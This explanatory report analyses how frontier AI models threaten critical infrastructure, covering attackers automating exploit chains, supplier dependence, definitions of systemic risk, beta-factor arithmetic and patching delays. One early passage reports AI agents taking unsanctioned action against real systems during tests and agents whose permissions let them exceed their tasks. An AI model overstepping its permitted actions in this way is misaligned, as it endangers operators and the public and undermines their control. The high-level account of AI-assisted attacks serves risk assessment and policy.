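# AI models as a risk to critical infrastructure: how the risk is assessed and governed

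## What it means for a model to be an infrastructure risk

Critical infrastructure is the set of systems, including power, water, payments, health care, transport and telecoms, whose disruption would seriously harm a society. In this report, an operator is an organisation that runs one of these systems, such as a utility, a bank or a hospital. In *Article 3* of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, "operator" instead covers everyone from the developer of an AI system to the organisation that deploys it. Operators of physical plant depend on operational technology, the computers and controllers that run equipment such as pumps, turbines and switches. For example, a small controller starts a pump when the level in a water tower drops and stops it when the tower is full.

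A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. People mostly encounter these models through the paid versions of chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude. A frontier model becomes an AI agent when it has tools and permission to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. For example, a coding assistant asked to fix a bug might read the files, change them and run the tests while the programmer is away for an hour.

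Some officials define frontier models more narrowly. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which oversees the EU's financial system as a whole, counts a general-purpose model as a frontier model only if it can "materially" affect cyber attack or defence. This definition, from the ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), shows that official attention has turned to cybersecurity. Infrastructure runs on software, and these models have become very good at reading, writing and breaking it.

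### Three routes to harm

A model can endanger infrastructure in three ways. People can use it to attack infrastructure. It can act beyond its task, inside the operator's systems or against someone else's. Or operators can come to rely on it, and then it makes a mistake, stops working, or is withdrawn by its supplier.

An attack usually begins with a vulnerability, a flaw in software or equipment that an attacker can use. The attacker then needs an exploit, which is a tool or method for using the flaw, and then a way to move from the first machine to the ones that matter. Each step used to need skilled people. The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) reports that attackers can hand nearly the whole sequence to a model: scanning for flaws, chaining several minor ones into a serious one, writing the exploit, fitting it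 to a particular target and spreading from the first compromised machine. Its main inference is that groups that could never have mounted an advanced operation can now aim one at a chosen institution on a fairly low budget.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave only to selected organisations, made this risk clear to officials. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that, in one test, Anthropic's security team compromised a web browser so that a hacker's website could read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. Bloomberg also noted that none of the vulnerabilities Anthropic described related specifically to financial institutions. They were in common software that banks use along with everyone else.

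The second route needs no attacker. An agent's permissions usually allow more than its instructions call for. An agent told to clear a backlog of alarms, for example, may be able to silence the alarms. An agent may also reach systems that its owner never meant it to touch. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and two developers each published accounts of agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems during tests, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). EU lawmakers had considered this route two years earlier. In the European Commission's text of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, *Recital 110* lists a model's "capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure" among the sources of risk.

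The third route is the loss of a model that a service depends on, without any attack or misbehaving agent. For example, if a hospital uses a model to sort its scans and the supplier has an outage, the queue stops. A supplier can also withdraw access, and the ESRB's July note records a real case. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic had been letting selected firms and governments use Mythos to find flaws in their own systems. It then suspended access, citing US export controls. Some EU institutions had only recently joined, and they lost a defensive tool through a decision that neither they nor their regulators had any part in.

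A model can also put infrastructure at risk while working exactly as its makers intended. For example, synchronised trading strategies could make asset prices move together. In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (2026), Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) lists a better view of this risk, and of which firms depend on AI, as one of three priorities for central banks. Dependence on AI is hard to trace even inside one company. The ESRB points out that AI sits in customer interfaces, internal agents, business processes and connections to outside suppliers, so an operator may rely on a model without having decided to.

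### Why the useful model is the dangerous one

AI models may threaten infrastructure even when operators buy them to make their systems safer or cheaper to run. A water company, for instance, might buy an agent to find and repair flaws in its control software.

The agent must find a flaw and show that it is real before repairing it. The most convincing demonstration is a working exploit, which is also what an attacker wants. The ESRB observes that developers first trained models to write high-quality code, and that the ability to break code emerged as a by-product. It suspects that a model trained specifically to find weaknesses would do better still.

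The agent also needs permission to change the software that runs the pumps, which means it can stop them. The company could withhold that permission, but then it would be paying for a list of faults that its engineers must work through by hand. If the agent does the job well for several years, the company has less and less reason to keep people who could do it unaided, and losing the agent for a day would then do far more harm than it would have at the start. A better model may make fewer mistakes, but for that reason the company will give it wider permissions and keep fewer people who can work without it, so a better model does not straightforwardly reduce the risk.

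### Three meanings of "systemic risk"

Trouble at one water company can become trouble for a country. Officials call this larger danger "systemic risk," and they mean at least three different things by the term.

The financial meaning of systemic risk comes from the aftermath of the 2008 crisis. *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009) defines it as a risk of "disruption to financial services" that is caused by an impairment of all or part of the financial system and has "the potential to have serious negative consequences for the real economy". Staff of the IMF, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national regulators, wrote the guidance for the G20 governments.

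The staff required both conditions, so a collapse in share prices that hurts the economy by reducing household spending did not count as systemic unless some financial service also broke down, for example because weakened banks cut their lending. A failure inside finance that never reaches the wider economy did not count either. The original shock may come from outside finance, so it could be a cyberattack. To judge how much an institution matters, the three bodies looked at its size, its links to others and its substitutability, meaning how far others could supply the same service if it failed. Clearing and settlement, the systems that complete trades and payments, often have no immediate substitute. The three bodies also warned against fixed lists, because in a weak economy the failure of a fairly unimportant firm can set off a general loss of confidence.

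EU lawmakers defined systemic risk starting from the model instead of the service. Under Article 3(65) of the AI Act, the risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model into whatever other companies build on it. Recital 110 gives examples, including disruptions of critical sectors and a chain reaction that affects an entire city.

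The third meaning comes from the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence survey to which more than 100 experts contributed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks are those from widespread deployment, and the report discusses two, to the labour market and to human autonomy. It places cyberattacks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions.

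One example shows how the three senses of "systemic" differ. Suppose attackers use a new frontier model to find a flaw in a controller that many water utilities have installed, and cut off the supply to a dozen cities for a week. Banks and card payments keep working, so this is not a systemic event in the financial sense. The risk probably qualifies as systemic under the AI Act, because the attackers needed a capability that only the most advanced models have and the harm is to public health, though a lawyer could argue about whether it spread "across the value chain". Bengio and colleagues would classify it as malicious use.

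The answers reverse in a case where most card processors screen payments with an older, cheaper model, and an outage at its supplier stops card payments for three days. The financial definition fits this case well, but the AI Act's may not, because the disruption didn't depend on the most advanced capabilities.

Neither definition was written with power grids in mind, but a looser one is easier to apply across sectors. The Atlanta Fed's *What is systemic risk anyway* (2009) favours George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott's definition over an official one. They define systemic risk as the risk that a whole system breaks down, and not just some of its parts. Their definition names no sector, though it doesn't explain what counts as a breakdown. For infrastructure in general, systemic risk can therefore be defined as the risk that a failure spreads through a whole system, or strikes all of it at once,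 instead of staying within one organisation.

### Many losses and one large one

A great many separate failures can add up to a large bill without amounting to a systemic event. The ESRB marks the difference with two words that are easy to confuse. Risk is "systematic" when attackers hit many institutions independently of one another. It becomes "systemic" when the attacks together impair what the financial system as a whole can do. (Investors use "systematic risk" for something else again, the market-wide movements that no amount of diversification removes.)

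For example, if criminals lock the records of thirty hospitals in unrelated attacks over a year, each hospital suffers, but its neighbours can take the patients it can't treat. If the same thirty hospitals are all in one region and lose their records in the same week, no neighbours have the spare capacity to take those patients.

The first kind of risk can therefore turn into the second without any new type of attack. The ESRB argues that supervisors have mostly been able to treat cyber incidents as local events because attacks seldom succeeded and seldom overlapped, and because coordinated ones took a lot of time and money. Cheaper, automated attacks weaken each of those conditions. At some rate of incidents the system can no longer absorb them, though the ESRB gives neither that rate nor a way to calculate it. It considers market infrastructures, such as payment, clearing and settlement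 systems, particularly vulnerable to that stress because they are harder to replace.

### How officials came to this view in 2026

On 7 April, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury at short notice to make sure they knew what Mythos and similar models might do. Regulators class all the invited banks as systemically important. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the worry was systemic and separate from the Trump administration's earlier quarrels with Anthropic. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that White House adviser Kevin Hassett then confirmed the meeting on television. The Bank of Canada met Canadian banks the same week.

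A month later, on 7 May, the IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) treated cyber risk as a potential "macro-financial shock". The IMF argued that because financial firms share software, cloud services and payment networks, a model that cuts the time and cost of finding flaws makes attackers more likely to hit many firms at once. Losses on that scale could strain funding and raise doubts about solvency. The IMF thought the danger was limited because few people had access to such models and specialised financial software is harder to attack than open-source code, but it expected both protections to erode quickly.

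The ESRB adopted its formal warning on 25 June and published it on 7 July. According to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026), its board had rated systemic cyber risk "elevated" in March and "severe" by June. The ESRB said that no fully effective framework for reducing the risk yet existed, partly because attackers can now build an exploit faster than operators can safely repair the flaw. It also listed dependence on a small number of AI providers as a separate danger. In the accompanying note, the ESRB conceded that there was little information on how the models perform in real use, though it found the available information consistent.

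In a letter to the G20 dated 28 August, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, warned that frontier AI could undermine confidence across the market, "especially due to highly concentrated third-party service providers" (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*). His previous two letters had mainly concerned other risks, chiefly the Middle East conflict and private credit (Central Banking, *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system*). The FSB (2026) described cyber risk as the "most immediate concern" raised by frontier models. Bailey asked financial firms to prepare for recovery, much as earlier warnings had, but he also asked governments to support the safe release of the models.

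These are all financial authorities. The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, also issued a general warning in June. But the ESRB's warning covers the rest of critical infrastructure in little more than a clause, in a sentence that continues "especially financial institutions". This focus on finance may reflect who is responsible for monitoring a whole sector more than where the danger is greatest.

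An opposing view is that the real weakness is decades of old software and dependence on a few suppliers, and that the model only exposes it. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) lend this view some support in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, because they worry less about new types of attack than about the scale on which AI can exploit technology that everyone shares.

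## Theory: how a shared model makes failures coincide

Reliability engineers distinguish two ways for several machines to fail together. In a common-cause failure, the machines fail because of something they share. In a cascading failure, one machine fails and its load shifts to its neighbours, which then fail under the extra load. Zio (2025) cites the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant as an example of the first and the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States as an example of the second.

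A frontier model could cause separate systems to fail at the same time, or cause a failure that spreads through one system. If five water companies use the same model to set their chemical doses, and an update makes it misread one type of sensor, all five can get the dose wrong on the same morning, even though no pipes connect them. If a grid operator's model wrongly disconnects a power line, the neighbouring lines have to carry its load, which can make them fail too.

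Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* divides a shared cause into a root cause, which explains why any one item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why the same cause could reach several. For the water companies, the root cause is the bad update and the coupling factor is the shared model. Rausand advises finding coupling factors by looking for similarities, such as the same software, maintenance staff or procedures. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, takes a similar approach, grouping components that are similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. This method is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because the model can couple a hospital and a water company that have no other similarity.

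### What a shared cause does to the odds

Engineers usually describe common-cause failures with a single number, the beta factor (β), which is the fraction of a component's failures that have a shared cause. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), the beta-factor method is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems.

The same arithmetic works for companies. Suppose there are *n* operators, and each has a probability *p* of failing in a given year. The chance that all of them fail is then about

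$$\beta p + ((1-\beta)p)^n$$

The first term is the chance that the shared cause occurs and makes all *n* operators fail. The second is the chance that they all fail for separate reasons in the same year.

If five operators each have a 1% chance of failing, and a shared cause accounts for 10% of that risk, the chance that the shared cause makes all five fail is 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000. The chance that all five fail from separate causes is about 6 in 100 billion, which is too small to matter. If the failures were fully independent, the chance of losing all five would be 0.01 to the fifth power, or 1 in 10 billion, so the shared cause makes that outcome ten million times more likely.

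An inspector who assesses each of the five companies separately and perfectly will record a 1% annual chance of failure for each, whether or not they share a model. Adding up the five reports gives 0.05 expected failures per year in both cases, so the total doesn't show whether they share a model either.

Past experience could even be falsely reassuring. The chance that at least one operator fails in a given year is 4.9% if failures are independent and 4.5% if they share the cause, because more of the failures then fall in the same year. A regulator would see slightly more years without trouble, and would wait a thousand years on average for a year in which the operators fail together. To learn β in time, the regulator has to find out what the operators have in common, which no single operator can tell it.

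Adding more operators that use the same model barely changes the chance of losing all of them. With a sixth company, the chance is still 1 in 1,000. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* (Jones, 2025) states the general rule for NASA's engineers that no amount of redundancy can reduce the risk of total failure below the risk from the common cause.

The 10% figure matches Jones's report that common causes typically account for about a tenth of all failures. Under IEC 61508, engineers estimate β by answering about 40 questions on matters such as physical separation and staff training, and the result lies between 1% and 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves. But these figures describe duplicated hardware, usually inside one plant. Rausand also notes that common-cause events are so rare that it is difficult to get statistically significant results about what causes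 them.

*An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method to digital control systems by looking for the attributes of software that would make redundant copies fail at the same moment. For an AI model, β depends heavily on the type of failure. When a supplier has an outage or withdraws a model, everyone who relies on it loses it at the same time, so β is close to 100%. When the model makes a mistake, β is probably lower, because the operators may have given it different information and a language model can give different answers to the same question.

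The formula also simplifies by assuming, as Rausand explains, that a shared cause hits either one item or every item. In practice, a bad update might reach only three of the five water companies because the other two hadn't installed it yet. The figure of 1 in 1,000 is therefore a guide to how much a shared cause can matter, not a forecast.

### Five sources of systemic risk

The beta factor covers one way a problem can become systemic. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for the ESRB's scientific committee, lists five sources of systemic risk in finance and examines how AI affects each.

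The source closest to the beta factor is common exposure, in which many institutions face the same risk factor. The triggering event can be small because it affects all of them. Cecchetti and colleagues compare this to a biological system that lacks diversity, where one change in the climate can bring down the whole system. An institution can also be exposed without knowing it, through a partner that is exposed.

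Their next source, interconnectedness, takes two simple forms. Institutions may form a chain, where a default at one end spreads along it and losses build up. Or they may each be exposed to a central hub but not to each other. An AI supplier with many customers is a hub. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that a hub is also a common exposure, so the two sources overlap.

Cecchetti and colleagues also list lack of substitutability, one of the tests in the 2009 guidance for the G20. Their examples include card networks, the central bank systems that settle large payments, and the faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024. Substitutability affects how long a failure lasts, which the beta factor does not measure. If the five water companies can go back to manual dosing within an hour, the shared failure is an inconvenience.

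The other two sources are more specific to finance. A liquidity mismatch exists when a bank owes its depositors money on demand but has lent that money out for years. If depositors lose confidence and all ask for their money at once, even a sound bank can't pay. Leverage is the use of debt in place of a firm's own funds. It magnifies gains in a boom, and in a bust it forces many firms to sell at the same time, which pushes prices down further.

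Cecchetti and colleagues then discuss eleven existing features of AI and two that may come later (loss of human control and complete reliance on AI). They rank the difficulty of monitoring AI systems first, and think it worsens all five sources. The table covers five of the others, with an invented example of each from outside finance.

| Feature of AI | Sources it worsens, according to Cecchetti and colleagues | How it might look elsewhere |
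|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Common exposure, interconnectedness, lack of substitutability, liquidity mismatch | A supplier fails, and a country's hospitals need months to move their scan-reading to another one |
| Model uniformity | Chiefly common exposure, but also liquidity mismatch and leverage | Several grid operators underestimate demand on the same freezing evening |
| Overreliance | Common exposure, interconnectedness, lack of substitutability, liquidity mismatch | Engineers at different water companies accept the same wrong advice |
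| Speed | Common exposure, interconnectedness, leverage | Agents switch off equipment faster than staff can notice the first mistake |
| Opacity | Common exposure, interconnectedness, liquidity mismatch | A hospital and its ambulance service don't know that their software relies on the same model |

They compare the opacity to that surrounding the insurer AIG in 2008. Many institutions had exposures to AIG, but even the firms that traded with it could not see most of the others' exposures. When AIG got into difficulty, the institutions all hurried to close their positions.

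These links are the judgement of four economists, who marked whether a feature worsens a source but not by how much. They warn that a feature with two links could be more dangerous than one with four.

### What carries over from banks to pumps

Common exposure, interconnectedness and lack of substitutability apply to power, water and health with little adjustment, but liquidity and leverage don't transfer well. A bank can fail because people believe it will, but a pumping station doesn't stop because customers doubt it. A utility may carry a lot of debt, but the debt doesn't directly affect the voltage. The nearest physical equivalents are probably panic buying, of fuel or bottled water for example, and running a system with very little spare capacity.

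This removes a large part of the scheme, because liquidity mismatch and common exposure are the two sources that Cecchetti and colleagues connect to the most features of AI. It also removes a remedy, since a central bank can lend cash to a sound bank the day it runs short, but no institution can supply a city with clean water in the same way. The tankers, generators and trained staff must already exist within driving distance, so lack of substitutability matters more for physical services than for finance.

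Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, started from infrastructure instead. They sort the risks from frontier AI into five dimensions:

- **Capability emergence** covers the new abilities that AI gives to attackers and defenders.
- **Infiltration pathways** are the ways into a system through training data, model files, updates and staff's unapproved use of chatbots.
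- **Cross-system propagation** is the spread of a failure from one system to others.
- **Control authority** concerns who really decides what happens in an emergency, when software acts faster than people can check it.
- **Response capacity** is an organisation's ability to detect a failure, contain it and recover.

In the earlier formula, capability emergence mostly changes *p*, since better attackers succeed more often. Infiltration can be the shared cause, for example when an attacker tampers with a model before dozens of companies install it. Propagation covers both β and cascades. Control authority and response capacity largely determine how long the damage lasts and how far it goes, neither of which the formula includes.

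Thapa and colleagues describe four mechanisms of propagation. The first is the shared model, through which a single compromise reaches many operators at once. The second is the familiar cascade through physical and digital links, to which AI adds new software links. The third is speed. A physical cascade may take hours, which gives engineers time to step in, but a cascade through automated decisions may be too fast for that. The fourth is a paradox of protection, in which neighbouring protective systems that each use AI react to one another and can amplify a disturbance they were meant to damp.

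Their evidence for this is thin, as they acknowledge. Of the 226 sources they kept, 157 concerned capability emergence and only 23 concerned propagation. The counts reflect what researchers have written about, not how often each thing happens. The search also ended in January 2026, before Mythos. Still, the idea of systemic risk depends on problems propagating from one operator to the rest, and that step had the weakest support.

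### Harm without a faulty part

Failures can also coincide when operators use different models and each model works properly. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) of Fraunhofer FOKUS, a research institute in Berlin, studied harms that arise when AI agents interact. They identified 17 risks in seven categories by reviewing the literature and building two detailed scenarios, one about an electricity grid and one about welfare payments.

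Communication risks arise when agents exchange too little information or do so in ways that people can't follow. Start-up risks arise when a system keeps repeating an early mistake. Limit risks appear after a long time, as agents settle into a harmful pattern. Exit risks arise when agents leave the system, and coalition-building risks arise when agents form groups within it. Resource management risks arise when agents overuse a shared resource or divide it unfairly. Complexification risks are combinations of simpler problems, including safe components that form an unsafe system.

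The grid scenario shows how a limit risk could work. Different trading agents buy and sell electricity for their owners but converge on the same behaviour. For example, thousands of them might charge their owners' batteries in the same cheap hour. Each decision is reasonable, but together they create a surge in demand that no one planned for. An engineer who tested each agent separately would find no fault, and the beta factor wouldn't capture the risk, because no agent has failed.

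*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) gives another reason such patterns can worsen over time. When agents make similar mistakes, they change the situation they all respond to next, such as a market price, so errors can compound.

The exit category also supplies a close parallel to a bank run, which seemed to be missing outside finance. Darius and colleagues describe agents that come to distrust a system and leave it, which reduces its performance and may lead to its collapse. If a grid depended on household batteries to balance supply and demand, and the agents controlling them all withdrew on the same evening, the operator would be in a similar position to a bank whose depositors all withdraw their money at once.

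The taxonomy doesn't rank the 17 risks by likelihood. Darius and colleagues say that systemic risks always depend on the domain, and that some of the 17 may not occur in a given domain. Controlled experiments with groups of agents are a better guide to which risks are real.

### When the grid and the model need each other

AI models run in data centres, which need electricity, cooling and network connections, and the companies that supply these have begun to use AI. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) lists energy grids, water distribution, health care and transport among the sectors that are building AI into their infrastructure. An expert interviewed for the paper called the relationship between AI and the oil and gas industry "almost like a cycle", since the industry uses AI from exploration to leak detection and data centre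 operators are beginning to seek their own direct gas connections.

A cycle of this kind can prolong an outage. Suppose a storm cuts the power to a region, and after some hours the phone masts and data centres there run out of backup power. The grid operator then loses access to the model it uses to plan repairs. Engineers have to plan them by hand, so the power stays off longer and more of the network goes down.

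The length of the outage depends on how strong the two links are. If the operator loses *a* hours of access to the model for each hour without power, and each hour without the model adds *b* hours to the repairs, a blackout that would have lasted *T* hours lasts *T*/(1 − *ab*) instead. With *a* at 0.5 and *b* at 0.4, a ten-hour blackout lasts twelve and a half hours, and with both at 0.9 it lasts about 53. Moderate dependence therefore adds little to the outage, but the added time grows very quickly as *a* and *b* both approach 1.

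The operator can weaken either link. If the model runs in a distant region and the operator has a satellite connection, *a* is small. If the engineers still practise restoring power without the model, *b* is small. But *b* can rise unnoticed as the model proves reliable and the engineers stop practising.

Finance is exposed to the same loop. Cecchetti and colleagues suggest that a failure in an AI system that runs a power grid or telecom network could quickly become a financial crisis, because it would stop digital payments and trading. The loop is plausible, but there is little data on it so far. Schön and colleagues conducted only six interviews, to illustrate a literature review, and focused mainly on environmental harm.

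### How much safer does a shared model have to be?

The calculation with five operators kept *p* at 1%, which biases the comparison against the shared model. Operators adopt a model because they expect it to do the job better, and the one most of them choose may well be the best available. If it makes every operator safer, that benefit may outweigh the shared risk.

Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when everyone who makes a certain kind of decision uses the same algorithm. According to *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved in 2021 that a shared algorithm can leave society worse off even if it is better than the alternatives for each individual user. For example, if two employers use the same excellent screening program, a good candidate whom it misjudges is rejected by both. A less accurate human screener at the second firm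 would make more mistakes overall, but might not reject that candidate.

Raghavan has since questioned part of the wider case against monoculture in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). Hedden and Raghavan warn against relying on a quick analogy with farming, where planting a single crop raises the risk of total crop failure. They doubt that monoculture makes it more likely that the same people are shut out everywhere, and they think arguments about people's control over their own lives can be made both for and against monoculture.

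They cover decisions about individuals, in fields such as hiring, lending and criminal justice. Infrastructure is more like the farm, because each failure does more damage when others happen at the same time, as with the thirty hospitals that lose their records in the same week. The greater this extra damage, the better the shared model has to be.

The table compares five independent operators, each with a 1% chance of failing, to five that share a model and have a β of 10%. The last column shows how low *p* must fall for the operators sharing a model to be as safe as the independent ones.

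| Measure of harm | Independent, *p* = 1% | Shared model, *p* = 1% | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1% |
| Average cost, if cost grows with the square of the number of failures | 0.052 | 0.072 | 0.73% |
| Chance that three or more fail | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% |
| Chance that all five fail | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0000001% |

If only the average number of failures matters, any improvement justifies the shared model. In the second row, where two simultaneous failures do four times as much harm as one and five do 25 times as much, the model has to cut failures by about a quarter, which a good model might do. In the last row, it has to make each operator ten million times safer, which no product will do. The break-even value there is roughly *p*ⁿ/β, so it also depends heavily on the number of operators. With two operators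 instead of five, a tenfold improvement is enough.

The last two rows are too harsh in one respect, because real operators already share operating systems, cloud services and equipment, so their failures were never independent. Suppose shared causes account for 2% of their failures before they adopt the model and 10% afterwards. The chance of losing all five is close to β*p* in both cases, so to keep it unchanged when β rises fivefold, *p* has to fall fivefold, from 1% to 0.2%, which is demanding but possible. The case for a shared model therefore depends on how high β already was and how much AI raises it. Settling that requires measurements of β, and the engineering figures for sensors and valves are a poor substitute.

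Operators could also lower β by using different models. Suppose three of the five keep the first model and two switch to a weaker one, which doubles their chance of failing from 1% to 2% a year. The average number of failures rises from 0.05 to 0.07 a year. If β is 10% for each model and the two models share no causes of failure, the chance of losing all five operators drops from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 430,000.

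The second model can be as accurate as the first. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. For those tasks, using different models costs more money but doesn't reduce accuracy.

A greater difficulty is that two models from different companies may be more alike than they look. They often have similar designs and training methods, and overlapping training data (*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, 2025). If a tenth of the first model's shared failures also affected the second, the chance of losing all five operators would rise back to about 1 in 10,000.

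Even a truly different second model might not reduce the risk of the harm that matters most. In the example, three operators still share the first model, so the chance that at least three fail together remains about 1 in 1,000. The second model is well worth using if the region can cope with losing four operators, but if it can cope with only two, some operators use a weaker model without any gain in safety.

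## Theory: what happens when software flaws are found faster than they are fixed

Even water companies that use different AI models, or none, share other software, and a flaw in that software can be a common cause of failure. The harm depends largely on whether operators install a fix before attackers learn to use the flaw. AI models have made finding flaws much quicker, but fixing them has not sped up as much.

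### From discovery to repair

Most flaws go through the same steps. A researcher notices that a program misbehaves in some unusual situation, checks that an attacker could exploit this, and reports it privately to the vendor (the company or volunteer group that maintains the program). The vendor confirms the report, writes a patch (a software change that removes the flaw), tests it and releases it with a public notice. Each operator that uses the program then has to install the patch, often after trying it on a copy of its system.

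By convention, the researcher keeps the flaw private while the vendor works on a fix. The ESRB notes that this disclosure window is voluntary but standard, and often lasts as long as 90 days for more severe flaws. Operators have also relied on a second delay, after the flaw is announced. The public notice usually described the flaw without supplying a working exploit, so attackers needed time and skill to build one and adapt it to a particular organisation.

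These delays help only against "n-days", flaws that a vendor has already patched and made public, and not against "zero-days", which attackers use before the vendor knows about them. But zero-days were fairly rare, because finding a serious flaw took a specialist a lot of work.

Because serious flaws were found slowly, operators could rank them by severity, likelihood of attack and the importance of the affected system. They fixed the highest-ranked ones quickly and left the rest for later.

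Even urgent repairs took a long time. According to CPO Magazine, Verizon's annual study of data breaches found a median repair time of 43 days in the year to October 2025, up from 32 the year before. Organisations had patched only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those under active attack. The credit-rating agency Moody's, using different data, found longer medians of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to be using and 107 days for the others (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*).

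### How the time runs out

The ESRB's July note argues that frontier models undermine this arrangement at several points. They find flaws quickly, including some that had gone unnoticed for years in thoroughly tested software. If attackers have such a model, they can exploit flaws that have no patch. Even if only defenders have one, they may receive more reports than they can handle, because the usual method requires a separate judgement about each flaw and each system it affects.

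Patches also help attackers, because the part of the program that a patch changes shows where the flaw was. The ESRB says that current models can consistently work back from a patch to the flaw in a very short time. Releasing a patch therefore puts operators who have not yet installed it in more danger. According to the ESRB, models can reportedly complete the whole sequence in much less than a day, and the time between the first attack and widespread automated attacks falls from weeks to hours. Some operators will then face "unpatchable time windows", in which attackers have an exploit before anyone could have tested and installed the patch.

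Attackers may not have to wait for a patch to find the flaw it fixes. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it concerned, well before the public patch. The programmer Simon Willison commented that this speed looks incompatible with open-source projects' practice of keeping flaws secret until a fix is ready.

Data on real attacks support the claim that operators have little time. Of the flaws that attackers used, 71% were first exploited within a week of disclosure, according to the security company Rapid7's report on the third quarter of 2026 (cited in Pogorelec, 2026). Attackers use only a small minority of flaws.

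Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, a newsletter from the investment firm a16z, describe a case that the security company GreyNoise documented. In late August 2026, one person used a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management product through two flaws that had been public for four days. The agents broke into the first victim in under four hours, and the campaign reached 395 organisations, half of them schools, in 48 countries.

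Operators can respond by installing patches faster, but the ESRB warns that hurried patching causes outages of its own. Suppose that each hurried installation has a 1 in 500 chance of stopping a system. An operator that makes 20 installations a year has about a 4% chance of at least one stoppage, and one that makes 200 has about a 33% chance. The risk in this example depends on the number of installations, so a vendor that bundles a thousand repairs into one update adds much less risk than one that releases them separately.

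Operators can instead test each patch properly and stay exposed in the meantime, or repair only the worst flaws and hope that attackers don't combine several minor ones. A more drastic option is to switch the system off. *Microsoft's Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row* (Greig, 2026) reports that the software company N-able took its hosted service offline in November and ordered customers to turn off their own servers, after a researcher published more than 30 serious flaws in its tool for managing networks remotely. N-able had no evidence of a successful attack on any of these servers.

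### Equipment that cannot stop

A water company can't easily switch off its pumps for a few days while it waits for a software fix, and it may not be able to stop them even for the hour it takes to install one.

A cloud company can patch its software much more easily than a pumping station or a hospital can. It can install a patch on a few machines, watch them for a while and then patch the rest. Customers notice nothing because other machines carry the load, and engineers can return to the old version if the patch causes trouble. A small pumping station may have only one controller and no spare. A hospital may have to wait for a scanner's manufacturer to approve any change to its software, and the manufacturer of an old scanner may no longer exist.

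The ESRB lists similar constraints for banks, including the need to keep services running, slow vendors, and old systems designed with little thought for security. These constraints are often tighter for industrial equipment. Suppose a power station can install patches only when it shuts down for maintenance every 26 weeks. A patch then waits 13 weeks on average, however quickly the vendor wrote it. The station installs 10 of every 26 patches in time if attackers need ten weeks to build an exploit, but only 1 in 26 if they need one week.

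Such an operator can protect old equipment by disconnecting it from the internet or putting a security device in front of it. But security products have flaws too. Greig reports that in the same week as the N-able shutdown, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave federal agencies three days to patch two flaws that attackers were already exploiting in an email security product.

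Small operators also have weak defences. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to a committee of the US Congress, identifies small water, energy and health care operators as particularly exposed. Skilled attackers may once have thought them not worth the effort, but automation reduces that effort.

### A worked example of a backlog

Suppose the software used by a group of utilities contains 1,000 hidden flaws. AI tools start finding 40 a week, and engineers fix 30 a week. A flaw counts as fixed only when the utilities have installed the patch. The backlog of known but unfixed flaws grows by 10 a week. It peaks at 250 in week 25, when no hidden flaws remain. The engineers keep fixing 30 a week and clear the backlog in about week 33.

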